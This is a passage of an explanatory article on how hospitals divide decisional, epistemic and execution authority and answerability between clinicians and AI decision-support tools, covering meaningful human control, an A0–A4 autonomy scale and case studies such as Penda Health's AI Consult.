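# Authority and human oversight over clinical AI decision support, settled case by case

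## Clinical decision support and the question of who is in charge

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients information, predictions or recommendations for a decision about care. *Clinical Decision Support*, a guidance page from ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, lists reminders, order sets for particular conditions, patient summaries, reference material and help with diagnosis. Developers have worked on such tools for decades, and many older ones apply rules that people wrote by hand. AI-based tools instead learn patterns from large collections of patient data, so a prediction about one patient may rest on correlations that nobody chose and that are hard to inspect. ASTP (2025), the same federal office under another name, found that 71% of US non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records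 in 2024, up from 66% the year before.

Clinical decision support ranges from risk alerts to systems that draft orders. A risk alert uses the vital signs and laboratory results in the record to calculate how likely an inpatient is to deteriorate, and warns a nurse or doctor when the figure passes a threshold. Predicting inpatient risk is the most common hospital use of predictive AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*. An image reader takes an image, such as a photograph of the back of the eye, and returns a grade for diabetic eye disease. A system that drafts orders comes closer to acting. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes one, Decision2Care, which can choose only from a predefined set of options. It records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it assigned to each option, and a clinician then approves,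 changes or rejects the proposed order. Its developers have evaluated it only retrospectively, so nobody yet knows how clinicians would use that record or how much time and effort the checking would take. Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, was also exploring agents for routine visits as a way to reduce appointment delays, according to Diaz (2026) in *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*.

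### What "in charge" can mean

A hospital that installs any of these tools needs to know who is in charge of the decision the tool informs. In ordinary talk, "in charge" covers at least four things. Decisional authority is the right to settle what care the patient gets. A source has epistemic authority when people take its word as a reason to stop weighing their own evidence. Execution authority is the power to put a decision into effect, for example by releasing an order or a prescription. Answerability is the duty to explain the decision to the patient and others and to bear the consequences.

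One person can hold all four, as a doctor working alone more or less does, but hospitals usually split them. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe an AI system that drafts a plausible chemotherapy dose for a patient with declining kidney function but may miss the local protocol, a recent dose change or the trend in the laboratory values. Suppose the patient hears what another cycle is likely to bring and chooses to continue, which is the patient's decision to make. The oncologist has the right to set the dose. But suppose also that the software's figures have been right for months and the oncologist has stopped recalculating them. The software then holds epistemic authority over the number, though no one granted it. A pharmacist releases the drug and could refuse to. If the dose does harm, the oncologist has to face the family, the hospital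 has to explain whether it tested the tool on its own patients, and the developer has to explain any known weakness in the model.

That last division follows a rule Pan and colleagues propose, that accountability should be proportional to operational control. Physicians answer for judgement in the particular case, institutions for local validation and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations. Pan and colleagues give patients the final say on choices that depend on the patient's values. The proposal is normative and draws on the literature without new data, so it is a sensible starting point for dividing responsibility, but it provides no evidence that hospitals which adopt it do better.

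Of the four, epistemic authority is the hardest to pin down, because it shifts by habit. A policy can name the person who signs, but it has much less influence over whom that person believes at the end of a long shift. Researchers call one form of this problem automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* describes the worry that AI, because of its reported superior performance, could replace clinicians as the source everyone defers to, creating a new kind of paternalism. Most authors covered in a systematic review, *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, expect physicians to keep their epistemic authority and remain responsible. But the same review notes that when physician and algorithm disagree, it is unclear how much weight the algorithm's suggestion carries. The expectation is therefore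 a prediction about how physicians will behave, which may vary from ward to ward.

Answerability is the only one of the four that software cannot hold. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* bases this claim on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino's account of a moral agent as someone who understands moral norms, acts consciously and assumes responsibility. One can accept the practical conclusion without settling whether machines are conscious. A model cannot sit down with a family or lose a medical licence, so a hospital that lets software decide still needs a person or an institution to answer for the decision.

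### How the system's role changes relations in the clinic

The split among these kinds of authority depends heavily on how the software sits in the work. Braun, Hummel and colleagues, in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, a summary of a journal article they published in 2020, separate three roles. A conventional system takes in patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider, much as a stethoscope or an ultrasound machine gives the clinician something to interpret. An integrative system requests and gathers patient data by itself, presents the result to the clinician and writes it into the record. A fully automated system reaches the decision and updates the record with no clinician present at that step. (Finer scales exist, including one with five levels.)

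A tool's role depends at least as much on how it is deployed as on the product itself. The retinal image reader is conventional if an ophthalmologist opens it during an examination. It becomes integrative if it collects photographs from the camera overnight and files its grades in the record, and fully automated if a grade of "no disease" sends the patient home for a year. A tool's role can also change without any change to its code. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, describes a class of semi-autonomous systems, between decision support and full autonomy, whose outputs staff may act on without mandatory review, typically because of workflow or infrastructure pressures. The paper 
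counts a diagnostic agent as autonomous when it analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input, produces an output meant for action, and has no required human review between output and action. By that definition, a support tool can become autonomous if a clinic's routine leaves out the required review.

Braun and colleagues trace the effects through three relations. The first is between clinician and machine. The clinician shares more agency with the tool as its role moves from conventional to automated, and the tool shapes expectations and verdicts even where the clinician formally decides. The second is between clinician and patient, who are supposed to reach a decision together. The tool's output gives them more evidence to discuss, which can help, but it may contradict what they had already agreed, and neither may be able to judge its quality. The third, between patient and machine,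 is newer. Patients supply data that may also be used to refine the system, and the system in turn shapes their care. In the conventional role, the clinician still leads this exchange. In the integrative role, no clinician is directly involved in gathering the data, and in the automated role, none is involved in the decision either.

These shifts disturb four notions that people normally use to judge whether a clinical decision was a good one:

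- Trustworthiness. Clinicians want a usable tool with a sound analysis of risks and benefits. Patients want better care, preferably with a clinician still there who can compare the output with professional experience.
- Transparency. One can ask by what calculation a system reached its output, or why that output is medically right. A system that has learned only correlations may leave the second question open even when an engineer can answer the first.
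- Agency. When an output has framed the problem before the clinician begins to think, it is no longer obvious who is guiding the decision.
- Responsibility. Designers, data curators, purchasers and clinicians all contribute. The familiar answer, that the clinician remains finally responsible, loses plausibility as the clinician loses the ability to second-guess the output.

According to the paper, the four affect one another. For example, a clinician can only partly understand an opaque output, and the patient understands it even less. The patient is then less able to take part in the decision, which weakens their trust and so makes them less willing to rely on the clinician's reading of the output.

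Braun and colleagues firmly hold that humans should keep decisional authority, with AI systems as auxiliary tools, and that important choices about treatment, resources and the weighing of risks need human supervision, reflection and approval. They leave almost everything else to context. They ask whether clinicians can still depart from a system's recommendation once expectations of it are high, or whether the burden of proof will shift to the clinician who deviates. They answer that this depends, first of all, on how strong the evidence is that relying on the system serves patients better in that particular setting. Even with strong evidence, they want clinicians and patients to deliberate about the remaining risks. This is reasonable, but they do not specify who holds the authority during a night shift or how much time that person needs.

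### Meaningful human control

Braun and colleagues draw on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. An early source is *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy. The UK government had promised that weapons would always remain under human control, but according to a defence ministry doctrine note, an aircraft that fired based on its own sensors could be "entirely legal" under certain conditions. Article 36 replied that some human always sets some parameters of a mission, so "human control" without further detail rules out nothing. It asked for three things in each individual attack: adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome among those who assessed the information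 and carried out the attack.

People soon dropped the words "individual attack" from the phrase. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that people were using it without specifying whether they meant control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. In November 2026 a review conference in Geneva failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty and gave an expert group two years to draft a text whose legal status remains open (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Medicine has the same ambiguity about what is being controlled. For example, a hospital may carefully control the purchase of a risk alert without controlling any individual alert.

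The terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" come from the weapons debate and are now in general use. A human in the loop approves each case, while a human on the loop watches the system run and steps in when needed. Neither guarantees much control because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, involving a person does not make that person effective, particularly over a system that works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. An operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on, an example Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, is in the loop but controls nothing that matters.

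Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to say what would be enough to make control possible, and arrived at two necessary conditions. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. They then treated the autonomous system as part of that mechanism.

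Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The test is whether the system's behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that was very successful at telling wolves from huskies, but which researchers found was detecting snow in the background. It would label a husky in snow a wolf. A retinal image reader that had learned to recognise the camera in the diabetes clinic would fail in the same way, however good its score on the test set. A system can also fail by missing a relevant reason. If a dying patient has refused intensive care, but an alert still triggers a transfer there because it wasn't designed to take refusals into account, the alert is tracking the patient's physiology but not the reason that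 ought to govern the decision.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the design or use of the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commander will make the morally relevant decisions, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the machine. The same failure can occur between a software vendor and a ward doctor. The responsible person need not be at the bedside, since responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink. For a clinical tool, it might trace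 back to the committee that approved it for patients on whom nobody had tested it.

Both conditions are demanding, but meeting them does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy both. The conditions also leave someone to decide which reasons are relevant, whose reasons they are, and how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the answers vary with context, and that a service robot in health care should respond to signs of distress more readily than one in a shop.

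### What health research has made of the idea

Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched five databases and an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines and found 42 health-related records that used the term "meaningful human control", all from 2016 to 2021. They coded 168 passages for who enables control, for what purpose, under what conditions, who exercises it, when, how, and who evaluates it. Depending on the category, between 103 and 161 of the passages left the matter unspecified, and 124 gave no purpose for the control. Two thirds of the records had only one or two paragraphs on the subject, and only 8 of the 42 mentioned tracking and tracing.

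Hille and colleagues group their findings into three strands, which they intend people to revisit repeatedly rather than work through once in order.

| Strand | Question | Whom the passages named most often |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling control | Who puts the conditions for control in place? | Designers (19), legislators (6), researchers (4) |
| Enacting control | Who exercises control, when and how? | Clinicians (25), patients (5), designers (4) |
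| Evaluating control | Who examines whether there is or was control? | Executive authorities (2) |

As the last row shows, writers who wanted clinicians to have control said almost nothing about who would check whether they had it. Hospitals as institutions hardly appear in any row, although they buy the software and set the staffing.

The review's search ended in September 2021, before hospitals had today's generative tools, and it required the exact phrase, so it missed work on oversight that used other words. Two of the review's three authors had helped bring the concept into clinical ethics, but if anything this makes the result more believable, since they report that their own favoured idea is mostly undeveloped.

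Hille and colleagues name two dangers in the idea of meaningful human control. The theoretical gap is that the concept seems finished, although no one in health has worked out what makes control meaningful in a given setting, with its many actors and conflicting moral claims. The labelling gap opens when people treat the phrase as a certificate and consider the use of a system justified because it "has" meaningful human control. They answer that humans may well control a system that it is still irresponsible to use, as when a surgeon has full command of a robot in an operation the patient never needed.

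### Why the matter has to be settled for each deployment

If the general concept leaves its key terms undefined, someone has to define them using local facts. A deployment is the use of one AI system for a specified task, in a specified place, by specified people, on specified patients. Changing any of these can change who is on duty to receive the output, whether they know what the system does badly, and whether they can reach the patient or a colleague who can overrule them. Hille and colleagues add that every clinical setting already has decision procedures, liability rules and an ethical framework, and that these set a minimum level of control that patients and staff can already claim.

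People close to a single system also disagree about its consequences. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, 5 of 11 health professionals and 4 of 20 patients thought that residents or general practitioners using the software might take over some of the cardiologist's work, while 7 of the professionals and 17 of the patients thought the cardiologist's role would stay the same. (The totals exceed the group sizes because at least one person in each group held both views.) The same software could lead to either outcome, depending on what a hospital permits or, if it sets no rule, on who is on shift. Such choices can also affect who is responsible. Most of the AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* held clinicians finally responsible, but some added that poor training on the system's intended scope could shift responsibility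 back to the developer.

Hospitals can share a template for dividing authority over clinical AI, but each has to check it against its own conditions. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 80% of hospitals used models from their records vendor, so many are installing much the same products. It is fair to object that having each hospital work out authority from nothing looks wasteful, and that small hospitals have few people to do it. They can reuse the vendor's evidence, the list of known failures and a draft division of roles. But staffing, patients and ward habits differ between hospitals, and on the account above these determine whether the person named as being in control can control anything.

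That check uses three tests of an arrangement, meaning a particular division of authority between people and software. An arrangement is necessary if something requires it, such as a law, a professional rule or the conditions attached to the product. It is feasible if these people can carry it out here, with the time, information and skill they have. It is desirable if its benefits to patients and others outweigh its burdens on them. The literature on control gives reasons to keep the three tests separate. According to one passage on surgical robots that Hille and colleagues reviewed, perfunctory validation by a human who lacks the time to form a judgement is not "meaningful" control, which concerns feasibility. According to another passage from the same work, surgeons may have to give up control in some emergencies for the patient's own good, which concerns desirability.

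A hypothetical rural clinic photographs the eyes of 300 people with diabetes each week and uses the image reader to grade the pictures. The terms of use require an ophthalmologist to confirm every grade before the patient hears it, so this review is necessary. It is also desirable, because someone whose case is missed can lose their sight and the patients want a doctor to look. But the ophthalmologist comes for only one eight-hour day a fortnight, when 600 photographs are waiting. At three minutes each, they would take 30 hours. The only problem with the review is that it isn't feasible, and a firmer instruction to the ophthalmologist won't change that. The clinic could pay for remote reading, photograph fewer people, or ask the manufacturer and the regulator whether different terms are possible. It should not use the grades until one of those options works.

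## Describing the deployment and who decides now

The first step in settling authority is to describe the work, before anyone argues about how much independence the software should have. Nobody could have spotted the rural clinic's problem, for example, without knowing how many photographs it takes, how often the ophthalmologist comes and how long a review lasts. The description needs to list what the software does and who already orders, refuses and steps in.

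### Splitting the system into tasks and actions

A whole product is too big a unit for the inventory, because the same product may inform staff in one place and act automatically in another. A deterioration score, for example, can appear on the ward list for a nurse to check, or it can summon the emergency team. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) summarises an evaluation of an alert that automatically activated a hospital's rapid response team. The notifications were associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more call-outs. The association may have other causes, and a hospital that only displays its score can't use this as evidence for its own system, because the evaluation covered a score that summoned the team.

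Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, classify each pair of task and action within its workflow. The task is what the software works out, and the action is what happens as a result. The way to find the pairs is to follow every output to the first thing it changes, such as a number on a screen, a draft order, a place in a queue or a dose. It helps to do this on the ward during a shift, because actual use may differ from approved use. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, warn of scope creep, in which staff use a tool approved for screening or triage to make diagnoses. *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask the vendor for an intended-use statement, a description of the workflow, the consequences of false positives and false negatives, and a documented way to disable the tool.

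Detect-A(K)I, for example, is a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, after heart surgery. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) review it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*. Its developers studied it in 7,507 patients, of whom 22.6% developed the injury, and it had a sensitivity of 78.0% and a specificity of 78.9%. In 1,000 such patients it would correctly flag about 176, miss 50 and wrongly flag 163, so only a little over half of its flags would be right. A flag is therefore a good reason to examine the patient, but a weak basis for changing treatment without an examination.

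Suppose a hospital uses a model like this to flag patients on the intensive care list and to pause the next dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. The inventory then has two columns.

| What to record | Flag on the patient list | Pause on the next gentamicin dose |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults just out of heart surgery | Those on gentamicin, some with an infected heart valve |
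| Users | Bedside nurse, intensive care doctor | Nobody has to see it; the nurse finds the dose blocked |
| Time available | Until the next round, about four hours | Until the dose is due, perhaps 20 minutes |
| Reversibility | An unneeded blood test does little harm | A nurse can give the dose late, but the infection has had those hours |
| What the AI cannot see | How the patient looks; fluids not yet charted | Advice the infection specialist gave by phone |
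| When it is unavailable | Staff go by urine output and blood tests | Old pauses may stay in place with nobody aware of them |

Calling an action "reversible" is less useful here than estimating, in hours, how long a mistake would take to discover and naming the post likely to notice it. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a separate paper on machines that physically handle patients, breaks recoverability into four parts: whether people can detect a failure, whether they can interrupt it, whether they can reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and whether its consequences are bounded. The same questions apply to drug orders. The gentamicin pause is easy to reverse once someone has noticed it, but noticing it may take a while at three in the morning. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters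 for safety. Its example is an agent that submits insurance requests, whose mistakes are in an outside system before anyone looks.

The people who do the job now are the best source on what information the AI lacks. Habli and colleagues mention the "end of the bed" test, in which a clinician looks at the patient and forms an impression that no electronic record contains. They also point out that non-AI systems already identify many deteriorating patients, but staff do not always escalate treatment as a result. This problem should come up before anyone fills in the table, because a more accurate score will not help much if nurses know who is getting worse but can't get a doctor to come.

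Utah's AI office published a draft law in November 2026, for the 2027 legislative session, that would require a similar inventory. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a hospital would have to document, for every AI tool, which version is running, what class of system it is, which patients it covers, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, who hears about failures, and who answers legal claims. The version is worth adding to the table because an update can change any of the other entries.

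### Mapping the authority people already have

For the action in each pair, the description covers who may order it, who may refuse it, who may escalate a concern about it and to whom, and who may stop it once it has begun. It describes the ward as it runs without the AI. In the gentamicin case, a resident prescribes under a consultant. The pharmacist can query the dose or decline to supply it. The nurse can withhold a dose that looks unsafe and call the resident, or the consultant if the resident doesn't listen. The infection specialist advises but does not prescribe. The patient can refuse the drug.

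The automatic pause would let the software hold back a dose, as the nurse and the pharmacist can now. If only a prescriber can lift the pause, the nurse would also lose some authority, because a nurse who would have given the dose on time would have to find a resident first. A default setting would have caused that change, perhaps without anyone at the hospital intending it.

Designers can also deliberately preserve existing powers. In Utah's pilots of AI prescription refills, pharmacists may escalate any AI-generated refill to a physician at the company, and each company must give them a direct way to do so, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Patients can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason.

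Job descriptions cover only part of this. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people govern shared resources, used the term "rules in use" for the dos and don'ts that people learn on the ground and that may appear in no document. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, apply Ostrom's seven kinds of rule to the oversight of clinical decisions in the National Health Service in England and Wales. Put as questions, they make a checklist:

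- Position. Which posts are there, and what does each one allow? Clinical posts run from doctors in training up to consultants. Digital specialists often had clerical pay grades and few senior posts, which left them badly placed to challenge an AI system.
- Boundary. How does someone enter or leave a post? Doctors need a licence and a training record. If software takes over the tasks juniors learn on, those juniors may later lack the skill to oversee it.
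- Choice. What may this person do right now? For a junior, that can depend on whether a senior is available and how far the senior trusts them.
- Aggregation. How do several opinions become one decision? Each admitted patient has a named responsible consultant, but colleagues and the patient contribute, and they can reopen a decision by asking for the reasons behind it. An AI recommendation may close off options too early.
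- Information. Who knows what, and who can ask? Seniors question juniors closely. Juniors are sometimes reluctant to share even plain facts with seniors.
- Payoff. What does each person stand to gain or lose? A trainee's progress depends partly on what seniors think of them. Seniors have professional reasons to train a junior, and weaker ones to oversee a piece of software.
- Scope. Which outcomes are possible at all? National guidance and budgets narrow the range of treatments.

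Morgan and colleagues conclude that "team in the loop" describes clinical oversight better than "human in the loop". They worked mainly from published literature and offer the analysis as a high-level example that needs empirical research, so their findings about the NHS can prompt a local enquiry but not replace one. The checklist is still useful for finding things that an organisation chart misses. For example, a policy may give the night resident the right to override the gentamicin pause, but answers to the choice and payoff questions may show that the resident has never met the consultant on call and would rather not wake them.

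A practical way to use the list is to answer it twice, first for the ward as it is and then for the ward with the AI in place. Wherever the answers differ, the deployment changes someone's authority, and someone should decide whether to accept the change.

### The A0 to A4 scale

Once the pairs are on paper, the hospital can classify them. Liu and Liu propose five levels, illustrated here with the kidney model.

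| Level | Name | What the kidney model would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the predicted risk of kidney injury |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend pausing gentamicin; a doctor writes any order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order to pause; a doctor releases it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Pause the dose itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the patient's kidney-related drugs over days, adapting as it goes |

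Liu and Liu assign the level according to who can put the action into effect and whether a person authorises it in the individual case. They also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead in time the software acts and whether its scope can change, but only to describe the configuration.

The action-enablement boundary, one of the two that matter most, lies between A1 and A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that are ready to execute. From A2 on, Liu and Liu require explicit, informed authorisation of the particular case before release. The step can look trivial on screen, but at A1 the doctor has to compose the order, which forces some thought about the drug and the dose, whereas at A2 one click is enough. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, describes an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk packages of work for clinicians to review.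 A package with only a summary and a suggestion is A1, but an order ready for signature makes it A2.

The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onward, the software acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. Other writers draw a line in much the same place. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes drafting a set of orders for approval from placing an order. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats Level 3 on its scale (L0 to L5) as the critical step from advice to delegated execution. Level numbers don't match across scales, so a vendor's "level 3" is hard to interpret without knowing which scale the vendor is using.

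A planning tool for lung surgery is a simple case of A0. It turns scans into a three-dimensional picture of the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon decides what to do with it.

Utah's refill pilots start at A2 and can move to A3. In the first phase, a physician reviews each refill the AI recommends before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI may send the refill to the pharmacist directly. The pairs distinguish dispensing the drug, which a pharmacist still does for every prescription, from issuing the refill, which has now crossed the delegation boundary. The paperwork doesn't show this difference, because a physician's name is on every refill in both phases. Another Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI writes initial acne prescriptions, has three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Each stage needs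 its own classification, because the level depends on whether a physician approves the individual prescription before it goes out.

The third system is harder to place because its level depends on the action, so a single label would hide much of what a hospital needs to know. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) proposes an agent that manages chronic disease and handles each action in one of three ways. It carries out low-risk operational actions alone, such as booking a follow-up visit, which is A3. For clinical actions near the risk threshold, it shows the clinician a recommendation and goes ahead if the clinician doesn't respond within a set time. This is also A3 on Liu and Liu's definition, because silence is not explicit authorisation and the clinician may be in theatre with the phone off, though many hospitals would call it human approval. For riskier or unfamiliar cases, the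 agent waits for a decision, which is A2 if the action is ready to release and A1 if someone still has to write the order. The agent's permissions also widen as it proves reliable, which pushes the whole design towards A4.

The scale is new and conceptual, and Liu and Liu call for independent tests of whether different assessors assign the same level and how much work the classification takes. They also stress that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. Their paper proposes two documents, an automation scope of practice and an autonomy safety case, to record and justify the authority a hospital grants. The level does not measure what is at stake. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation that trial participants read before consenting. The two can have the same autonomy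 level but very different consequences, so the inventory should record both the level and the consequences.

### When an advisory score decides

A pair's level shows who releases the action, but not necessarily what determined it. Leivaditis and colleagues call a tool supportive if it leaves the clinician's independent assessment and available choices substantially unchanged. It has "effective decision influence" if its output shapes which options people consider, how they rank them, or whether they think a patient is eligible for treatment.

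The main example is a risk score for heart surgery. A predicted 20% chance of dying around the time of the operation describes one risk, but the decision to operate also depends on the risk of not operating, the alternatives and what the patient wants. The score becomes an implicit veto when staff treat "high risk" as "not a candidate" without anyone openly making that judgement.

This can happen at A0. Suppose doctors refer 20 people for valve surgery in a month, and a coordinator, short of meeting slots, passes on the 12 with the lowest predicted mortality. At the meeting the surgeons freely disagree with the score, and an audit of their decisions would find that they often judged independently. But no surgeon has considered the other eight patients. An audit would have to start from the referrals, not the meeting, to find them. Deaths won't necessarily expose the mistake because, as Leivaditis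 and colleagues point out, a prediction of futility can help to bring about the outcome if it leads clinicians to treat less intensively.

A tool's influence can improve clinical decisions. In one study reviewed by Leivaditis and colleagues, ten thoracic surgeons assessed 140 cases with and without a three-dimensional planning tool of the kind described above. The tool made no recommendations, but with it the surgeons' accuracy in choosing the operation rose by 8% and their selection errors fell by 35%. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that clinicians can also harm patients by ignoring a well-validated model because they prefer their own experience, and that a model's influence should grow with the evidence for it. That seems right, but a hospital can only apply this principle if it knows how much the tool influences decisions.

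Much of what it needs is in records it already keeps. These signs suggest that an advisory tool is deciding:

- Some patients never reach a person with the authority to treat them, and the score predicts which ones.
- A referral form, booking rule or eligibility criterion contains a cut-off from the tool, and no one can name who chose it.
- Departing from the output takes a written reason or a second signature, while accepting it takes one click.
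- Clinicians accept outputs faster than anyone could read the record.
- Notes give the score as the reason for a decision and mention neither the alternatives nor the patient's wishes.
- Decisions change when the tool is down. An outage is a free experiment, and comparing that day's decisions with an ordinary day's may reveal more than a survey of staff.

A low override rate alone is weak evidence that clinicians accept a tool's outputs uncritically, because they would also rarely override a tool that is usually right. It is stronger evidence when someone checks a sample of the accepted outputs and finds errors.

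Pairs that a hospital has classed as A2 need a stricter check. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft names five arrangements that would not count as meaningful review: spot checks of only some outputs; review only after the patient has the result; a sign-off that attests only that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in; a default under which the output takes effect unless a clinician objects; and review by someone whose caseload, time or information doesn't allow a proper judgement of the case. The first four leave at least some cases without a real authorisation, and in the fifth the authorisation isn't informed. A hospital that finds any of these in an A2 pair should record the pair as A3 until it has fixed the review.

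## Arrangements in which a clinician decides every case

Two tools at the same autonomy level can divide a decision between clinician and software differently, depending on when the clinician sees the output. A clinician who decides every case may see the output from the start, only after forming a judgement, only when the software flags a possible error, or as a finished plan to sign. The first three arrangements are normally A0 or A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, and the fourth is normally A2.

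### Output shown from the start

The software processes the image or record before the clinician opens the case. The clinician then looks at the patient's data and the output together and records one decision. Radiologists call this concurrent reading. In the retinal clinic, the ophthalmologist would open each photograph with the AI's grade beside it. This is fast because the clinician reads each case only once. The output can also point to something a tired reader would miss. But the clinician never forms an opinion without the AI, so when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the clinician would have reached the same decision alone.

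A primary care clinic in Boston tried a version of this with AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who described their problem to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked follow-up questions and gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses. The clinic then sent a summary and the transcript, which included the list, to the clinician who would see the patient.

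Clinicians filled in 60 surveys after these visits, 16 of them without having had a chance to read the material. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time, and 57% of the time they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered. Some disliked receiving the material outside the time they set aside for preparation, because they ended up reviewing the same patient twice.

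The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients who completed both steps, but at the top for only 55. Clinicians who always settled on the first entry would therefore have started 43 visits with the wrong diagnosis. The physicians who supervised the chats warned of this danger, known as anchoring. The study could not measure anchoring, because every clinician was meant to receive the list. It found that the clinicians' diagnoses and AMIE's were of similar quality, but for the same reason this is little evidence of what the clinicians would have concluded unaided.

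### Output shown after the clinician's own judgement

In sequential reading, the clinician first reviews the case without seeing the AI's output and records a provisional judgement, which the system locks. The system then shows the output. If the two differ, the clinician reviews the case again and records a final decision. Because the record holds the first judgement, the output and the final decision, a hospital can count how often clinicians changed their judgement after seeing the output and check whether the change was right.

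This arrangement takes clinicians more time. Suppose an ophthalmologist grades 60 photographs in a three-hour session, at three minutes each. If the AI disagrees about six of them and each second look takes four minutes, the session runs 24 minutes longer. The AI has saved no reading time, but the patients have had a second opinion. The extra time may be justified where a missed case means someone loses their sight, but not where patients are already waiting months.

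Sequential reading fails when the first judgement is a formality. A clinician in a hurry can enter anything to unlock the output, which turns the arrangement into concurrent reading. People also defend what they have already committed to, particularly in front of a patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, met this second problem while designing its AI Consult tool. Penda first considered running the AI only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and it was uncomfortable to take them back. The output therefore has to arrive after the clinician has formed a judgement but before anyone has acted on it or told the patient.

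A different problem arises when the second opinion is optional, because the clinician who most needs it may see no reason to ask for it. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians clicked a button to request feedback on a visit. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of the responses and rated 85 good or outstanding and none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on.

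### A background check that interrupts only on a suspected error

Penda's second version dropped the button, and its clinical officers type their notes as usual. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship, and they deliver much of Kenya's primary care. Each time they leave one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds. Green shows a tick, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, after which they can change the decision or leave it as it is.

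The clinician always decides first, so this is a form of sequential reading, but the software interrupts only when it finds a problem. It suits places where nobody senior is available to check routine work. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

Much of Penda's design work went into deciding when to interrupt clinicians. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because a clinician can hardly choose tests without them. Missing details of the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first, but these alerts were so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold. The green tick also mattered, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

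#### The 2025 study

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

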